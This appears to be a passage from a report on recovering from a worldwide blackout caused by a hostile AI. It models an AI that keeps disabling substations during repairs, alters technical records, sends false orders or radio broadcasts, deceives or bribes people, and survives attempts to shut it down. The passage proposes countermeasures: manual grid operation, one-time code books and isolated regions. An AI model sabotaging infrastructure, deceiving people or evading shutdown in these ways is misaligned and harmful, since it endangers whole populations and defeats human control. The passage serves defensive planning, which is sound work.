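Recovery teams might also have to do without the AI tools they used every day. A company that used AI to write its software and plan its maintenance might have few staff who could do either without it.

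Most drives keep their contents for at least a year without power, so digital records could survive a long blackout. Records altered by the AI would be more dangerous than lost ones, because staff notice when a wiring diagram is missing but may trust one that is subtly wrong. They could be sure a record was unaltered only by checking it against a copy the AI could never have reached, on paper or on a drive in a locked cupboard.

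After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked his chief librarian about microfilming the record of civilization and burying about ten copies around the country, according to an account by Ord quoted in Rodriguez's draft. The librarian drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes, which they dropped partly because university libraries far from any target would probably survive. An AI attack would also spare printed books, but many technical manuals and drawings now exist only as files.

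### An AI that keeps control

An AI with its own electricity could go on attacking while crews made repairs. Suppose crews repair r sites a day and the AI disables a share q of the working sites every day. The number of working sites then rises towards

W = r / q

and cannot go higher. Take the earlier example of 3,000 substations and 150 crews who each repair one a day. Without interference they finish in 20 days. If the AI disables 2 percent of the working sites each day, they need about 26. At 10 percent they never finish, because repairs and new losses balance when 1,500 sites are working. To get all 3,000 running, they would need more than twice as many crews or a way to cut the AI's success rate by more than half.

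Disconnecting the substations from every network would cut that rate much more. Software cannot open a breaker that only works by hand, so the AI could not directly control a grid that people ran manually, though running it that way would take thousands of extra staff. The AI might still interfere by sending crews false orders, misdirecting fuel deliveries, or bribing or deceiving people into damaging equipment. If it controlled drones or robots, it could attack the equipment itself.

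Studies of natural disasters do not apply in this case, because they assume that the damage stops growing once the event is over and that nothing tries to undo the repairs. The estimates of 7 and 16 percent rest on the same assumptions. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that people might cut off the world's electricity to stop a runaway AI, but their figures do not cover an AI that survives the attempt. Rodriguez's calculation about scattered survivors would also fail, because a single opponent could attack many groups at once and their fates would no longer be independent.

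War is a better comparison. Ukraine has repaired its grid under repeated attack for years, but with help from allies whose factories were safe. If an AI could reach every continent, no country would have such allies. Recovery would then depend less on spare transformers than on whether people could find the AI's computers and cut their power, and on what the AI was trying to achieve. An AI that needed people to maintain its hardware might leave them enough electricity to do so, while one that did not need them could prevent recovery.

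No AI has ever kept control of a power grid while people tried to repair it, so nobody can usefully estimate the probability of this happening. It is much less likely than an attack that ends, because the AI would need secure power, working computers and some way to affect the physical world at the same time.

### Backup radio and advance plans

Shortwave radio can cross oceans without satellites, cables or a working grid, because the upper atmosphere bends the signal back to Earth. Denkenberger and colleagues propose ten large stations that can send and receive across oceans, and 4,000 smaller receivers that can print messages when connected to a laptop and printer. All would have backup power and stay unplugged until needed. About 80 percent of the world's population would live within roughly 40 kilometres of a receiver, a day's journey without a motor vehicle. The researchers estimate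 that the system would cost about 5 million dollars.

The first broadcast would tell people that a plan existed and that they should not panic. Later ones would explain how to make water safe, keep warm, build a wood stove or adapt a car for an animal to pull. Over the following months, crews would gather undamaged radios and generators so that more cities could reply. The world may also have about 1.5 million amateur shortwave stations, though many would lack power.

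The researchers designed this network mainly for solar storms and nuclear pulses, but a hostile AI could also send false instructions over it in a familiar voice, because anyone with a transmitter can broadcast on shortwave. Stations could guard against this with sealed books of printed codes, each used once to prove that a message was genuine. The laptops would need the same care as a utility's spare computers, and would have to stay off the internet from the day they were set up.

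Radio is useful only if there are good instructions to broadcast. The paper recommends testing the instructions on people with no training and rewriting them where the testers fail. Governments would also have to agree in advance on where people should move if their area could not support them. The total cost, including the radios, tests and planning, would be between 30 and 50 million dollars.

The paper's estimates of how much this would help differ widely. The conference poll implies that about $30 million of preparation would cut the long-term damage from a worldwide loss of industry by 40 percent, while Sandberg estimated 3 percent. The poll's figure has the weaknesses described above, and the audience was judging an untested plan. Sandberg's figure seems safer to rely on, and even a 3 percent reduction would be a large benefit for the price.

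Jehn and colleagues add that governments should agree before a disaster to keep trading afterwards, because bans on food exports can spread from country to country. For an AI-caused blackout, governments would also need to settle who decides that a network is clean, what proof is enough, and which systems to reconnect first.

Governments could also plan to preserve a source of outside help if they ever had to cut the power to stop an AI. They could leave one large region running, with its data centres off and its links to other networks cut, to supply power, crews and parts to its neighbours. The AI might survive there, so the region would have to be one where inspectors could check every large computer.
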